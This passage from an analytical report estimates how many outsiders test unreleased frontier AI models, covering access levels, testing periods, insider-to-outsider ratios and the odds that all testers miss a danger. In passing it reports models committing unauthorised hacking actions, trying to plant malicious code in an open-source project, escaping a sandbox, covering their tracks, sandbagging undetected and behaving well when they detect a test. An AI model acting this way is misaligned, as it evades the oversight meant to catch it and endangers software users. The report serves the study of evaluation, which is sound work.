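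Asking people directly would not help an estimator much more. METR lists confirming that it does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake, because a listener could use a few honest denials to work out what it does have access to. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock sessions. Staff must also base any comment about a developer on public information, so a researcher who has seen something alarming in an unreleased model cannot hint at it by saying that no other company has anything close.

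These rules protect the developers' secrets, and without something like them METR might get no access. They also prevent most colleagues from seeing a puzzling transcript and offering a different reading. More of METR's staff can see its methods and tasks, so they can still criticise the design of a test. AISI is several times larger and divides its work by subject, so the share of its staff who see any one model may be smaller still.

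### What each level of access can establish

Two testers with grade 2 visibility can differ greatly in what they see of the same model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups these differences under access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the output. The tester may also get the raw chain of thought, snapshots from training, a helpful-only version of the model, and the ability to switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers.

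Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning (further training on examples the tester supplies) as grey-box access. White-box access is full access to the internals, including activations (the signals inside the model as it works) and gradients (which show how changing one part of the model would alter its output).

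The information can cover training data, deployment plans, safeguards, or the company's own test results. The amount of detail varies a lot. In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A tester with the fullest information could check such an assurance against the internal reports and transcripts.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels.

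| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including chain of thought and a version without safeguards; basic information; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, and some abilities that refusals would otherwise hide | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, and whether the company's own results are sound |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, classifier responses and a description of the company's test methods; at least 20 business days | A firmer upper limit on what the model can do, and how well safeguards withstand targeted attacks | What is happening inside the model, and the raw evidence behind the company's results |
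| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Many abilities and behaviours that prompting misses, and whether the company's claims match its evidence | Anything that even these methods fail to bring out |

An example shows why log-probabilities help. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers, and has time for 1,000 attempts, has about a 90% chance of never seeing it:

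$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

A tester who can see the probabilities behind each word may be able to estimate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear. When a model refuses or underperforms on a task it could do, a little fine-tuning can bring the ability out.

At AL1, the chain of thought is often the best clue that a model is holding something back, but it is becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could underperform without getting caught when testers instructed it to. Testers with the same grade of access can therefore see less with each new model.

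Charnock and colleagues write that the lowest level, AL1, gives testers too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, but their table requires at least 20 business days for AL1, the same minimum as for AL2. By that standard, a developer who offers black-box access for a week has not reached even AL1. The highest level was still hypothetical in January 2026, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. However, Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, and developers may have allowed more in private.

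Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly within reach. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given AISI and the American centre several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how these worked and where they were weak. Deeper access carries risks. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size, for instance, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using the kinds of controls that auditors accept in other industries.

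On the four-grade scale, AL1 and AL2 are both grade 2. AL3 adds much of what grade 3 covers but might not reach grade 4, which also depends on the company's monitoring and security.

### How long testers get

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest list of testing periods. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, so the original reports are a safer source for readers who need certainty. The entries below come from this list and cover launches from September 2024 to April 2026.

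| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under a week |
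| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In seven of the ten cases, the testers had eight days or fewer. None of the tests lasted 20 business days. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest, with access beginning four weeks before launch and testing taking three weeks. Many developers never disclosed how long testers had, so these ten cases may not be typical.

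The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how imprecise these numbers are. Charnock and colleagues give it as less than a week in one place and one week in another. AISI received the model on Monday 22 September and Anthropic launched it the following Monday, which is seven calendar days but only five working days. The testers also had to leave time to write up their results and for Anthropic to read them.

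Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, ahead of the model's launch on 5 February. It decided against giving a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. A count of outside observers would still include Apollo's researchers, even though the public learned nothing from their access.

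Time can matter more than the size of the team. If AISI had put 20 people on Claude Opus 4.6, their three working days would have come to 60 person-days. Five METR researchers working on GPT-5 for three weeks would have put in 75. (Both team sizes are invented for the comparison.)

For the second half of 2026, testers' complaints are more informative than published dates. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how fast it would accept requests. If three groups equally shared a cap of 60 requests a minute, a test that needs 100,000 requests would take one group about three and a half days of continuous running, which is longer than a three-day testing period.

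Cost was another complaint. Someone had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the open market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the American centre's annual funding.

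These complaints fit the earlier pattern, but they come from people who would like more time and money, and Axios did not publish a list of testing periods with them. The executive order's 30 days would be longer than any period in the table, but 30 days is the maximum, and the order's tests cover only hacking.

A tester can also get no time at all. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI, the largest outside team, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations afterwards. Nobody has publicly explained why AISI could test Mythos 5 but not its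 successor, and neither side has said that the relationship is over. METR, also an outside group, did test the new model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

### Counting the outside observers of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model whose hacking ability the company classes as critical, so there was a strong reason to show it to outsiders before release. The system card has sections on tests by AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan, and OpenAI also mentions outside testing with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. We can't tell from the organisations' names how many people took part, so every team size here is an assumption.

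AISI could easily end up in the tally twice. It tested the model's alignment, and also its monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the model's reasoning could catch it misbehaving. The number of people involved is

$$N = A + M - B$$

where *A* is the alignment team, *M* is the monitorability team and *B* is the number of people on both. In the low case, the same eight people do everything. In the middle case, two teams of 12 have six members in common, which gives 18 people. In the high case, two teams of 20 have nobody in common, which gives 40.

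The high value for contracted experts comes from an earlier model, GPT-5. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested it with more than 70 experts, according to miclchen, who notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's staff count as outsiders under the definition used here because OpenAI does not employ them, but an estimate limited to people without a stake in the developer would exclude them.

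| Outside observers of GPT-6 Astra | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| Apollo Research | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Gray Swan | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Contracted experts and jailbreak testers | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| American government | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Any other evaluators | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total with grade 2 visibility** | **23** | **74** | **177** |
| Of these, also grade 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
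| Of these, also grade 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The low estimate for the American government is zero because its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary. The true number is probably higher, because hacking is the government's top priority for testing. As with the insiders, the extremes are unlikely, and 40 to 120 is a fairer range.

The grade 3 figures assume that OpenAI lets a few outside reviewers read its unredacted findings, as Anthropic promised to do for Mythos Preview. For grade 4, the best-placed outsider would be someone at AISI who worked on both sets of tests. Even that person might know little about OpenAI's security, and quite possibly nobody outside the company knew enough to judge the whole. The table excludes early customers with grade 1 visibility.

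AISI accounts for about a quarter of the middle total, or two-fifths excluding contracted experts. If Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have had a similar set of testers, Anthropic's decision removed a large share of the model's outside observers.

The total also looks smaller in working time. If each of the 74 people spent five full days on the model, they worked 370 days in total, or about one and two-thirds years of work for one person.

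### The range for the industry

It is better to start from the organisations and estimate how many of their people tested or read transcripts from at least one unreleased frontier model during 2026. Multiplying 74 by five companies would give 370 but count many people several times, because a METR researcher, unlike an insider, might test one company's model in spring and another's in autumn.

| Group | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
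|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 10 | 18 | 30 | 25 technical staff named; share assumed; high adds leaders and collaborators |
| Apollo Research | 8 | 18 | 40 | Assumed |
| AISI | 30 | 60 | 130 | Over 100 technical staff reported; share assumed |
| American testing centre | 10 | 25 | 40 | Derived from its staff ratio with AISI; share assumed |
| Other American agencies | 0 | 20 | 100 | Assumed; includes classified testing |
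| Other evaluation firms | 10 | 30 | 60 | Assumed |
| Contracted experts | 30 | 100 | 300 | Assumed |
| Total | 98 | 271 | 700 | |

Roughly 100 to 700 people outside the developers had grade 2 visibility of some unreleased model during the year, with a middle estimate of about 270. The main source of uncertainty is the number of contracted experts. Changing that number from its low estimate to its high one, while keeping the other groups at their middle estimates, raises the total from about 200 to 470. The same change for either AISI or the other American agencies raises the total by only 100. Without any contracted experts, the middle estimate is about 170.

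Developers already hold most of the information an estimator lacks. A company has to create an account or key for each outside group, and its logs record when and how much the group used it. OpenAI could replace several rows of the Astra table by asking each group how many people shared its key. But the government might refuse to publish the number of classified testers even if every developer agreed.

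The count depends as much on the definition of an observer as on the missing data. The estimate of 270 includes a biologist who spent two afternoons asking a model about pathogens. If observers needed 20 business days with the model, none of the ten tests in the list of testing periods would qualify, except perhaps METR's work on GPT-5, if its access lasted until the launch.

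## Measuring how the inside-to-outside ratio has changed

The inside-to-outside ratio is the number of insiders with direct visibility divided by the number of outside observers, for the same model and the same grade of visibility:

$$R_g = \frac{I_g}{O_g}$$

Here *I* is the number of insiders, *O* is the number of outside observers and *g* is the grade. A ratio of 10 means ten people inside the company could see the model's risks for every one outside it. Of the models below, only GPT-4 has a published list of names for both groups. For the others, the company's total headcount can be used for *I*, which gives an upper limit on the ratio. In some years the headcount is missing too.

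### Seven models from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs. It held back the larger versions because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and released the largest nine months later. OpenAI had around 100 staff that March (OpenAI, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists four outside partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. It doesn't give the number of people with access at each one.

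The partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure interface for sampling its text, or both. Anyone who held the model could in principle fine-tune it or examine its internals, which is more than most testers can do today. Students at Brown University and the Technical University of Munich rebuilt GPT-2 themselves, so they didn't need permission. Students can no longer do the same with a frontier model, because the cost of training one was approaching $1 billion by August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

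GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), included the developer's own discussion of misuse and bias. In June, OpenAI opened access to approved customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* names eight companies that had already piloted the service, along with researchers at the Middlebury Institute. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) adds a ninth, the game maker Latitude. Most of these people were building products, so they had grade 1 visibility. OpenAI also ran a programme for academics, which had tens of thousands of applicants by September but had admitted only a "very limited number of researchers" (OpenAI, 2020). There is no reliable headcount for OpenAI in 2020.

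The record is much better for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and that more than 50 of them tested the model before its release in March 2023. The acknowledgements name 41. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money, and found it ineffective at this. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. The Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by the end of the year. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in 2023.

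The American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their access as lasting a "limited period". Other outside testers worked with a series of snapshots of the model from October until early December, just before the full release. Some compared o1's answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The institutes published their results in their own report, not in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). Neither document gives the number of testers in the parts that describe this work.

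For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the best available number comes from miclchen's list, which includes more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team, plus METR and other groups. For 2026 there are two models to consider, because Anthropic never made Claude Mythos Preview generally available, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the usual way. Palazzolo's organisation chart, last updated in May 2026, puts Anthropic at around 3,000 employees. If Anthropic grew at a constant percentage rate between its two reported headcounts, 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, it would have had about 3,300 employees in early April 2026, so 3,000 is a reasonable figure for the Mythos announcement.

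| Model | Developer's staff | Outside observers before release | Their access | First internal use to release | Staff per outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 100 | Four organisations; people unknown | The model itself, or an interface for sampling text | At least 9 months to full release | Unknown |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Unknown | Nine named companies and a few academics | Use through an interface | Unknown | Unknown |
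| GPT-4 (2022–23) | 375 | More than 50 people | Early versions; no fine-tuning for ARC | About 7 months | Under 7.5 |
| o1 (2024) | Unknown | Two government institutes, METR and individual experts | Snapshots, for a limited period | About 10 months to the preview version | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Unknown | More than 70 people at Microsoft, plus METR and others | For METR, from four weeks before launch | Unknown | Unknown |
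| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 3,000 | Government bodies and other groups; people unknown | Testing before the announcement | 6 weeks to the announcement; no general release | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 4,500 to 8,000 | 40 to 120 people (estimated) | Alignment, monitoring and jailbreak tests | Unknown | About 80 (38 to 200) |

The months in the table are not all counted from the same event. For GPT-4, they are counted from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For o1, they are counted from the earliest known date of the project, when there may not yet have been a model worth using. For GPT-2, they are counted from a public announcement. Only Anthropic has given the date when staff across the company could start using the model.

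### Which way the ratio has moved

By total headcount, the ratio has risen sharply. OpenAI had at most 7.5 employees for each outside tester of GPT-4 and about 80 for each outside tester of GPT-6 Astra. Even with the lowest staff figure and the highest number of testers, the ratio for Astra would be 38, five times the GPT-4 figure. GPT-5 probably falls in between. If OpenAI grew at a constant percentage rate from 770 people in December 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026, it had about 2,800 when GPT-5 came out, or at most 40 for each outside observer.

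When a company is growing this fast, the ratio depends heavily on the date of the headcount. Using the 2023 figure of 770, instead of the 375 from the month before GPT-4's release, would give a ratio of 15 for the same model and testers.

Some of the growth is in technical staff rather than sales staff. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, which summarises an analysis in *Fortune*, gives annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 as 97% at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. At those rates, technical staff would grow 15-fold over four years at OpenAI, 40-fold at Anthropic and 2.6-fold at DeepMind. A ratio calculated for OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at DeepMind, where the number of insiders may have grown more slowly than the number of outside testers.

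The ratio for people who look for risks, however, may not have changed in three and a half years. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists 62 of OpenAI's own adversarial testers, not counting two repeated names, who tried to make the model misbehave. The inside-to-outside ratio is 1.5 using the 41 named outsiders, or about 1.2 using "over 50". (One name appears both on the outside list and in the credits for OpenAI's economic evaluation, so the two groups were not entirely separate.) For Astra, the middle estimates are about 60 testers inside OpenAI and 74 outside, a ratio of 0.8. If OpenAI had the same proportion of testers among its staff as Anthropic, it would have about 170, and the ratio would be 2.3.

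But the comparison is unreliable, because the 62 people credited for GPT-4 made up a sixth of the company. Many of them are also credited for work on security, products or training, and they may have spent only an afternoon trying to break the model. If a sixth of OpenAI's staff had done the same for Astra, that would be about 1,000 people, and the ratio would be over 13. That seems unlikely because OpenAI's staff now include a large sales force, but the company has not published a comparable list.

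The headcount ratio has the opposite weakness. When OpenAI had 375 employees, a large part of the company helped to build GPT-4, and most employees could probably find out what the model was like. A random employee out of 6,000 is likely to know less. The number of insiders who could see the risks has surely grown, but by less than the headcount.

The kind of people who do outside testing has also changed. OpenAI recruited most of its GPT-4 testers as individuals, choosing them for their research or experience, and did the same for GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the testers alphabetically by first name, with more than 50 before the letter M. By 2026, about 44 of the estimated 74 outside observers of Astra belonged to organisations that routinely test models, including two government bodies that did not exist when OpenAI was testing GPT-4. These organisations can reuse their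 methods and compare a new model with the last one, which is difficult for an individual expert on a short contract.

More formal arrangements have not consistently given outside evaluators more access. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside access still depended on the developer's discretion, was often black-box, and rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. It cited the government institutes' tests and pilots with METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that most evaluators still tested a copy of the model through an interface and could not see the developer's live internal systems. METR's work inside four companies in early 2026 is a significant exception, since nothing in the record for GPT-4 resembles it.

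The timing may even have got worse. OpenAI was recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 seven months before launch, at about the time it finished pretraining the model. But models keep changing after early testing begins. The released version of GPT-4 could handle longer texts and solve some problems better than the versions ARC had tested. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final model, and to fine-tune it, before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities. Testers who arrive three weeks before launch see something closer to the product. Ideally, the same people would have access both early on and just before launch.

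### Models that stay inside or go to a few partners

All these ratios describe the period before release, because a much larger public is expected to examine the model afterward. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so the number of outside observers stayed limited after the announcement, and the ratio remained relevant for as long as the model was in use.

At grade 1, the ratio for a restricted model can still be low. Suppose 100 partner organisations each let 50 people use Mythos Preview (both figures are invented). There would be about 3,000 employees to 5,000 outside users, a ratio of 0.6, even though the public had no access. These users would be searching their own software for flaws, and most would have no reason to check whether the model was hiding its actions. Counting them as outside observers would hide how few outsiders were studying the model itself.

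Restricted release dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. It later gave people access to GPT-3 by application. But models are now more valuable to their owners. OpenAI was not using GPT-2 to do its engineers' work, so keeping the model private brought little commercial benefit.

AI Frontiers built the argument of an August 2025 essay on this change. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but planned to hold back for months another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI Frontiers expected such gaps to widen for the commercial reason that Stix and colleagues had given four months earlier: a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner if it is kept private. The public, policymakers and outside auditors would then be unable to see the most capable models, even though thieves would want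 those models most and a flaw in one could pass to the models it helped to build.

AI Frontiers proposed that companies tell the government more about their internal models, and that the American testing centre examine models earlier in development. It also suggested that the delay before release could give defenders time to prepare, since security companies might use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview eight months later was similar to this approach.

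The essay's forecast has held up fairly well, but it overstated how hidden internal models would be. METR examined internal models at four companies within seven months, and Anthropic described the incidents with Mythos Preview in detail. However, METR needed invitations, and the public depended on what Anthropic chose to disclose. If a model is never released, an estimate of observers "before release" would have no end date, so an estimator would have to count the people with access in a particular month instead.

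There may also be many more internal models than outsiders realise. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Some may have been minor variants, but a ratio for the company's flagship model would leave out all the others.

### How far ahead the insiders are

Counting people doesn't measure how long insiders have the model to themselves. The information lead is how long insiders know something before well-connected outsiders learn it. Buck tried to estimate it by comparing a job at a frontier company, and the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn *n* months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5. The median view among the company employees Buck asked was similar, but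 Buck is not very sure of the figure and would like someone to run a proper survey.

The estimate came out after the Mythos announcement, so it applies to 2026. It also applies to someone with Buck's contacts inside the companies. A legislator's assistant or a professor without such contacts would be further behind, but nobody has estimated by how much.

The 2.5 months measure the value of inside information rather than the delay before it becomes public. A crystal ball of this kind can show only what will eventually get out, so no value of *n* would reveal an incident that a company keeps secret for ever. Buck's estimate allows for such secrets by asking how much news about other things would be equally useful. Outsiders who wait ten weeks therefore won't necessarily know everything an employee knows now.

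Buck ranks three kinds of inside knowledge by importance. The most important is knowledge of safety practice, such as how companies train a model's character, what problems they run into and how managers react to signs of trouble. Knowledge of model capabilities comes second, and the technical details of algorithms come last. Some employees told Buck that what they learned inside had moderately changed their view of the danger that models will pursue unwanted goals, while others reported no big change.

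The clearest long leads concern capabilities. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. Buck chose both examples because they stand out, so averaging them would exaggerate the normal lead. Buck also mentions an algorithmic discovery about the best balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew of it before DeepMind published it, so several companies share this kind of lead.

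Buck expects the lead to shrink in the near term because of competition. OpenAI could once hold back a leading model for seven months, but a rival would now probably overtake it in that time. Companies tend to release models soon after training and testing them, so outsiders do not wait long to see what the models can do.

Buck thinks the lead could grow again later if one company's models speed up its research so much that it gets far ahead of the others. It could then keep its best model private. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell finished products, such as coding assistants, instead of direct access to a model, which makes it harder to tell how the underlying model works. Each month of delay would also be more harmful if AI research were moving several times faster. Outsiders who were two months behind might be studying problems that no longer mattered, and might learn of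 a decision only after it had become irreversible. Buck thinks regulation and employees' demands could counteract these changes, especially after a visible incident.

Mythos Preview fits both parts of the forecast. Anthropic published test results six weeks after wide internal use began, far sooner than OpenAI did with GPT-4. But most outsiders still could not use the model, so they learned about it from accounts by Anthropic and a few other testers.

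If a company's staff has grown enough, insiders can get more combined experience with a model before anyone else hears about it, even when their lead is shorter. If all 375 people at OpenAI had used GPT-4 for seven months, they would have had about 2,600 person-months with it. If all 3,000 people at Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for six weeks, they would have had about 4,200. Both totals are upper limits, and they compare different companies.

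### What open-weight models add

Outsiders can examine some very capable models without asking a company for access, because anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Buck thinks these models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers train them with less computing power and worse data.

An insider's advantage starts when the closed model exists, so it can last longer than the gap between the public releases of that model and an open-weight equivalent. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. Outsiders have then waited about four and a half months for an equally capable model whose internals they can study. If the company never releases its model, there is no public release date from which to measure the gap.

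Waiting for open weights can still be worthwhile, because a researcher who has them gets white-box access for as long as they like, on their own computers, and needs no permission to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box methods have proved most useful on open models, where they have uncovered harmful behaviour and signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. Outsiders can also use an open model to estimate what a closed model of similar ability might help an attacker do, and to develop tests before their next few days of access to an unreleased model.

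Researchers cannot learn from an open-weight model what happened inside another company. When Mythos Preview broke out of a sealed-off computer, the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. Running an open-weight model would not have revealed that incident or how many others there had been. Two models with the same benchmark scores may also misbehave in different ways, because their developers trained them on different tasks and rewarded them for different things.

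Similar scores also don't mean similar training. Buck suspects that developers of open-weight models train them heavily on the outputs of stronger models, a process called distillation, which would make the developers' own methods look more advanced than they are when judged by the gap in scores. An outsider who studied the distilled model might learn little about how the stronger one acquired its abilities. Grade 4 visibility also depends on what permissions a company's agents have, who watches them, and whether anyone could stop them in time, and an outsider can't learn any of this by downloading another company's model.

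### Publication and disclosure

Everyone without direct visibility depends on what the companies publish. The longest-running measure of what they disclose is an annual index that began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Researchers score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals the sources of its training data or how it tests for risks. The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and rose to 58 in 2024. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), reported an average of just under 41.

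Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled. In 2023, the researchers used only information that was already public. For the next edition they asked companies to submit reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers the 14 that did. These reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which accounts for much of the improvement. In 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so some of the decline comes from a harder test and a different group of companies.

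Comparing the same companies in 2024 and 2025 removes the second problem but not the first. All six for which Wan and colleagues list a change went down:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The average fall is 15.5 points, but without Meta and Mistral it is less than 7. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to collect its information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so a fall of five points could reflect less effort on the form as much as greater secrecy. OpenAI's 14-point fall is harder to dismiss. The strongest evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing specific facts they used to reveal. AI21 Labs, for example, one of the top scorers, gave the computing power and energy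 used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

For the risks of unreleased models, the total score is a crude measure, because several indicators cover topics such as energy use and data workers' pay. A company could do well on those without letting any outsider test its next model. More relevantly, companies tended to publish many evaluations but too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat them. Only some let third parties test their models before release.

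Outsiders may also be getting less information from research papers. Business Report mentions that Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing commercially sensitive research, which may have made the lab less attractive to academics. If other companies do the same, discoveries like the one about model size and data might stay inside companies for longer, or get out only when employees change jobs. But Anthropic, at least, now discloses more about incidents, and its account of Mythos Preview covers failures that a company could once have kept quiet about.

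OpenAI now discloses less about who tests its models. In 2023, it named the people inside and outside the company who had tested GPT-4, so a reader could count them. For GPT-6 Astra, it named several of the organisations involved but did not say how many people each one assigned.

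## Testing whether so few observers can detect the dangers

By the middle estimates, about 60 people inside OpenAI and 74 outside it looked for risks in GPT-6 Astra before release. Whether that is enough depends on how likely each person is to find a given danger and how often they all miss the same one. Nobody has measured either number for a frontier model, but experiments and the incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of their size, and simple probability shows how much each matters.

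### The chance that everyone misses

Suppose *n* observers look for the same danger, each finds it with probability *p*, and they work independently. Each one misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them miss it is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 20 observers each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a danger, the chance that all of them miss it is about 12%. With 74 observers, it is below 0.1%. If this model were right, a few dozen mediocre testers would be plenty.

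Detecting rare behaviour takes far more people. One example is Mythos Preview covering its tracks, at a rate of one in a million transcripts. If the estimated 150 people who test for risk at Anthropic each read a different thousand transcripts, there would be an 86% chance that none of them saw a case. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 people reading a thousand each, or a program that could screen three million transcripts and recognise the behaviour.

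The value of *p* also varies between dangers, and an average hides this. Suppose each of 20 observers has a 20% chance of finding each danger in one half of the list and no chance of finding any in the other half, perhaps because nobody has thought of a test for those. The average *p* is still 10%, but the chance that all 20 miss a danger picked at random is now about 51%, because they miss every danger in the second half.

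### Observers who make the same mistakes

A standard way to allow for this kind of overlap is to replace *n* with the effective number of observers, the number of independent observers that would be worth as much as the larger group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between any two observers. It is 0 if one observer's success doesn't change another's chance of success, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With *r* at 0.3, 20 observers are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the chance of a miss rises from 12% to 73%. The table keeps *p* at 10% and compares 20 observers with the estimated 74 outsiders for Astra.

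| Correlation *r* | 20 observers are worth | All 20 miss | 74 observers are worth | All 74 miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12% | 74 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 48% | 8.9 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 73% | 3.2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 82% | 2.0 | 81% |

The effective number of people cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 when *r* is 0.3, however large the group. Going from 20 people to 74 therefore reduces the chance of a miss by only two percentage points. With the original 20, lowering *r* to 0.1 would reduce it by 25 points, and tripling each person's *p* to 30% instead would reduce it by almost 40.

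These percentages are only an illustration, because the formula comes from the statistics of averages. There it gives the number of independent measurements that would produce an equally precise mean, whereas detection needs only one success. The formula can still come close, as in the example with two halves, where *r* is about 0.11 and the formula also gives 51%. But suppose that 30% of the time all 20 observers rely on a single shared test, which works for everyone or for no one, and that otherwise they work independently. Then *r* is 0.3, as in the table, but the true chance of a miss is about 36%, half of what the formula gives. An estimator who knows only *r* can conclude that overlap makes a group much weaker than it looks, but not by exactly how much.

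*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same program on their own, then ran all the versions on a million test inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were hard, and people tended to go wrong in the same places.

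AI testers have more in common than those programmers did. They often run the same benchmarks on the same version of a model, and colleagues may also share assumptions for social reasons. The model itself can also lead testers to make the same mistake. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will falsely reassure every tester whose setup looks like a test.

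### Estimating what two teams both missed

If two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to what neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B has found half of A's problems. If B is equally good at finding all the others, its 10 problems are half of the total:

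$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The teams have found 16 different problems between them, so an estimated four remain unseen.

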